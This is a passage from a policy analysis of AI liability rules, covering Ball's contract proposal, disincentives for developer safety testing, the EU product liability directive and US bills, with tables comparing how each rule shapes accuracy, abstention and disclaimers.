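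Ball's more ambitious idea is to let AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use. The developer might promise a florist generous compensation for mistakes but offer a hospital much less, because the risk is greater. Developers that take part would receive a shield against tort claims. Ball would probably require them to publish basic information about reliability and evaluations, so customers could compare models. In Tsoy's model, business customers that can observe safety and bargain over it give the provider a reason to invest in it, which supports part of Ball's proposal.

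A reader of Ball's essay objected that an injured outsider has no contract with the developer. Ball had suggested that contracts could include compensation for such people. But an outsider, such as a roofer, wouldn't be at the negotiation, and neither party would gain much by promising them a large sum. Legislators would have to set a minimum amount of compensation, which would make the contract more like ordinary liability.

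Ball points out that vaccines, rocket launches and cell phone towers all developed with some protection from lawsuits. That fits the history of vaccines and small aircraft, but it doesn't show that protected firms made better products.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

When a company tests its product, it creates records that plaintiffs may use to show that the product could cause the harm and that the company knew, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can therefore discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, even though society depends on them to understand those risks.

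But negligence law also gives developers some reason to test, because testing is evidence of care. OpenAI defended itself against Raine's parents by stating that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release. The parents alleged that the company had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Ignoring a risk can also count against a developer. Volokh notes that OpenAI's 100-page document on GPT-4 discussed hate speech and advice on self-harm at length but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation.

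Strict liability wouldn't solve the problem, because plaintiffs would still have to prove that the product caused the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing between an API, which can record how people use a model, and a downloadable version, which leaves no such record. Victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to trace the attack to the downloaded model. Under negligence, the developer would at least have to consider that a jury might find the riskier release careless.

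Legal protection for internal testing might favour accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a developer expects to pay $10 million a year in claims. A $1 million test would reveal a flaw, and fixing it would cut the claims to $6 million. But if plaintiffs could use the test records to prove what the company knew, the remaining claims would double to $12 million, more than the developer would pay without testing.

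| Rule | Total cost without the test | Total cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $10 million | $13 million |
| Courts can't use the test records | $10 million | $7 million |
| Developers owe an extra $5 million if they didn't test | $15 million | $13 million |

Under ordinary liability, the developer doesn't test, although the test would prevent far more harm than it costs. Either of the other rules would lead it to test. A 2005 federal law sets a precedent for protecting test records by keeping certain hospital analyses of medical errors out of most lawsuits. But the roofer might need the test records to prove that the developer knew its system confused companies with similar names. One compromise would be to protect the records only when the developer reports and fixes the flaw.

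Ramakrishnan prefers the approach in the last row. Legislatures could increase damages when a developer failed to look for and disclose the harm, or did not hire competent independent evaluators. Even so, Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to make sure developers investigate.

The problem is probably less serious for ordinary factual errors than for the dangers that worry Ramakrishnan most, such as help with biological weapons. Outsiders can ask a chatbot thousands of questions and count the mistakes, as Artificial Analysis does. But they can't see which fixes the developer rejected or what those fixes would have cost, so protection for internal records would still matter in a negligence case.

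### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless, and it counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. An AI system's developer counts as a manufacturer, even if it offers the system free as part of its business. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the starting date by one day, so the rules cover products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. They can also cover an older AI system if an update substantially changes it after that date.

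Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of private data, but not for financial loss alone. The roofer's company would therefore get nothing for its cancelled contracts. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out the same gap for customers who lose money through an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for them. The directive can also make a company liable when it sells someone else's agent under its own brand, but only for the kinds of harm listed above.

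It is unclear whether the directive covers false medical advice from a chatbot. The directive excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, but covers damage that software causes when it runs. A chatbot's answer is information that software produces by running, so either rule could apply. In a 2021 case under the older rules, the EU's highest court considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer will probably cite that case, and a patient will answer that a chatbot's advice, unlike a newspaper's, is written for the individual user.

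If courts accept the patient's argument, several details would favor accuracy over disclaimers:

- A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and contract terms can't exclude liability to an injured person.
- The release of a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so developers have less reason to delay improvements.
- If a developer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the defect is likely.

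The last rule answers part of Ramakrishnan's concern, because it gives developers a reason not to hide evidence. It does less to address tests that a developer never ran. A developer could also avoid the problem by refusing to answer questions about medication, and nothing in the directive discourages that.

The rules need national laws to take effect, and many countries are late. Germany, the Netherlands and six other countries had published bills by August 2026, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), and Hungary had completed its law the previous December. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that business groups want guidance on the presumptions because they fear countries will apply them differently.

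A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring fault-based claims under national law by giving them access to evidence and presuming a causal link in some cases. It wasn't limited to physical harm, so it might have helped with some of the financial losses that the product rules leave out. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

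Debate over AI liability rules has continued since their withdrawal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for new rules. A week later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

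### Proposals in the United States

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim and classify AI systems as products, settling a question that has divided American courts. Injured people and state attorneys general could sue over careless design, missing warnings or unreasonably dangerous products, and developers couldn't use their terms of service to avoid liability. How much the bill improved accuracy would depend on whether courts treated a false answer as a design failure, and whether they accepted a warning about errors as a sufficient defence.

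Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from liability when licensed professionals such as physicians use their systems to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about its system, including known limitations. Unlike the conditional rule that De Chiara and colleagues studied, this protection wouldn't depend on whether the professional had checked the system's answer. The published information could still encourage accuracy if it helped physicians recognize more accurate systems and pay more for them. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, the bill will have to be reintroduced.

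States have mostly made smaller changes. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that they took reasonable care. California and New York have also passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they guard against catastrophic risks. These laws partly address Ramakrishnan's concern about disclosure, but they don't cover everyday falsehoods.

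### Comparing the rules

In the table, an asterisk marks a prediction supported by some evidence; the other predictions come from theory. The evidence on strict liability comes from medical devices, implants and small aircraft, where the law often mixed strict liability with negligence. The evidence on immunity comes from vaccines and aircraft. The evidence on AI consists of a few cases, mainly Walters's suit and how OpenAI and Google handled complaints.

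| Rule | Accuracy | Abstention | Disclaimers | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence judged by industry custom | Developers keep up with rivals | Little change | Permanent notices stay* | Rare* |
| Negligence judged by available methods | Improves where good checks exist | Rises where they don't | Less useful | Rare |
| Strict liability | Improves if the cost is moderate* | Rises for risky questions | Little legal value | Most likely, especially for free features* |
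| Duty to act after a complaint | Little change beyond the disputed claim* | Blocks on names or claims* | Little change | Rare* |
| Immunity | Depends on customers and publicity | Falls | Less needed | Least likely* |
| Contract with a tort shield | Improves where customers can measure it | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Unlikely |
| EU product liability rules | May improve for health answers | May rise for health answers | Can't cure a defect | Possible for small developers |
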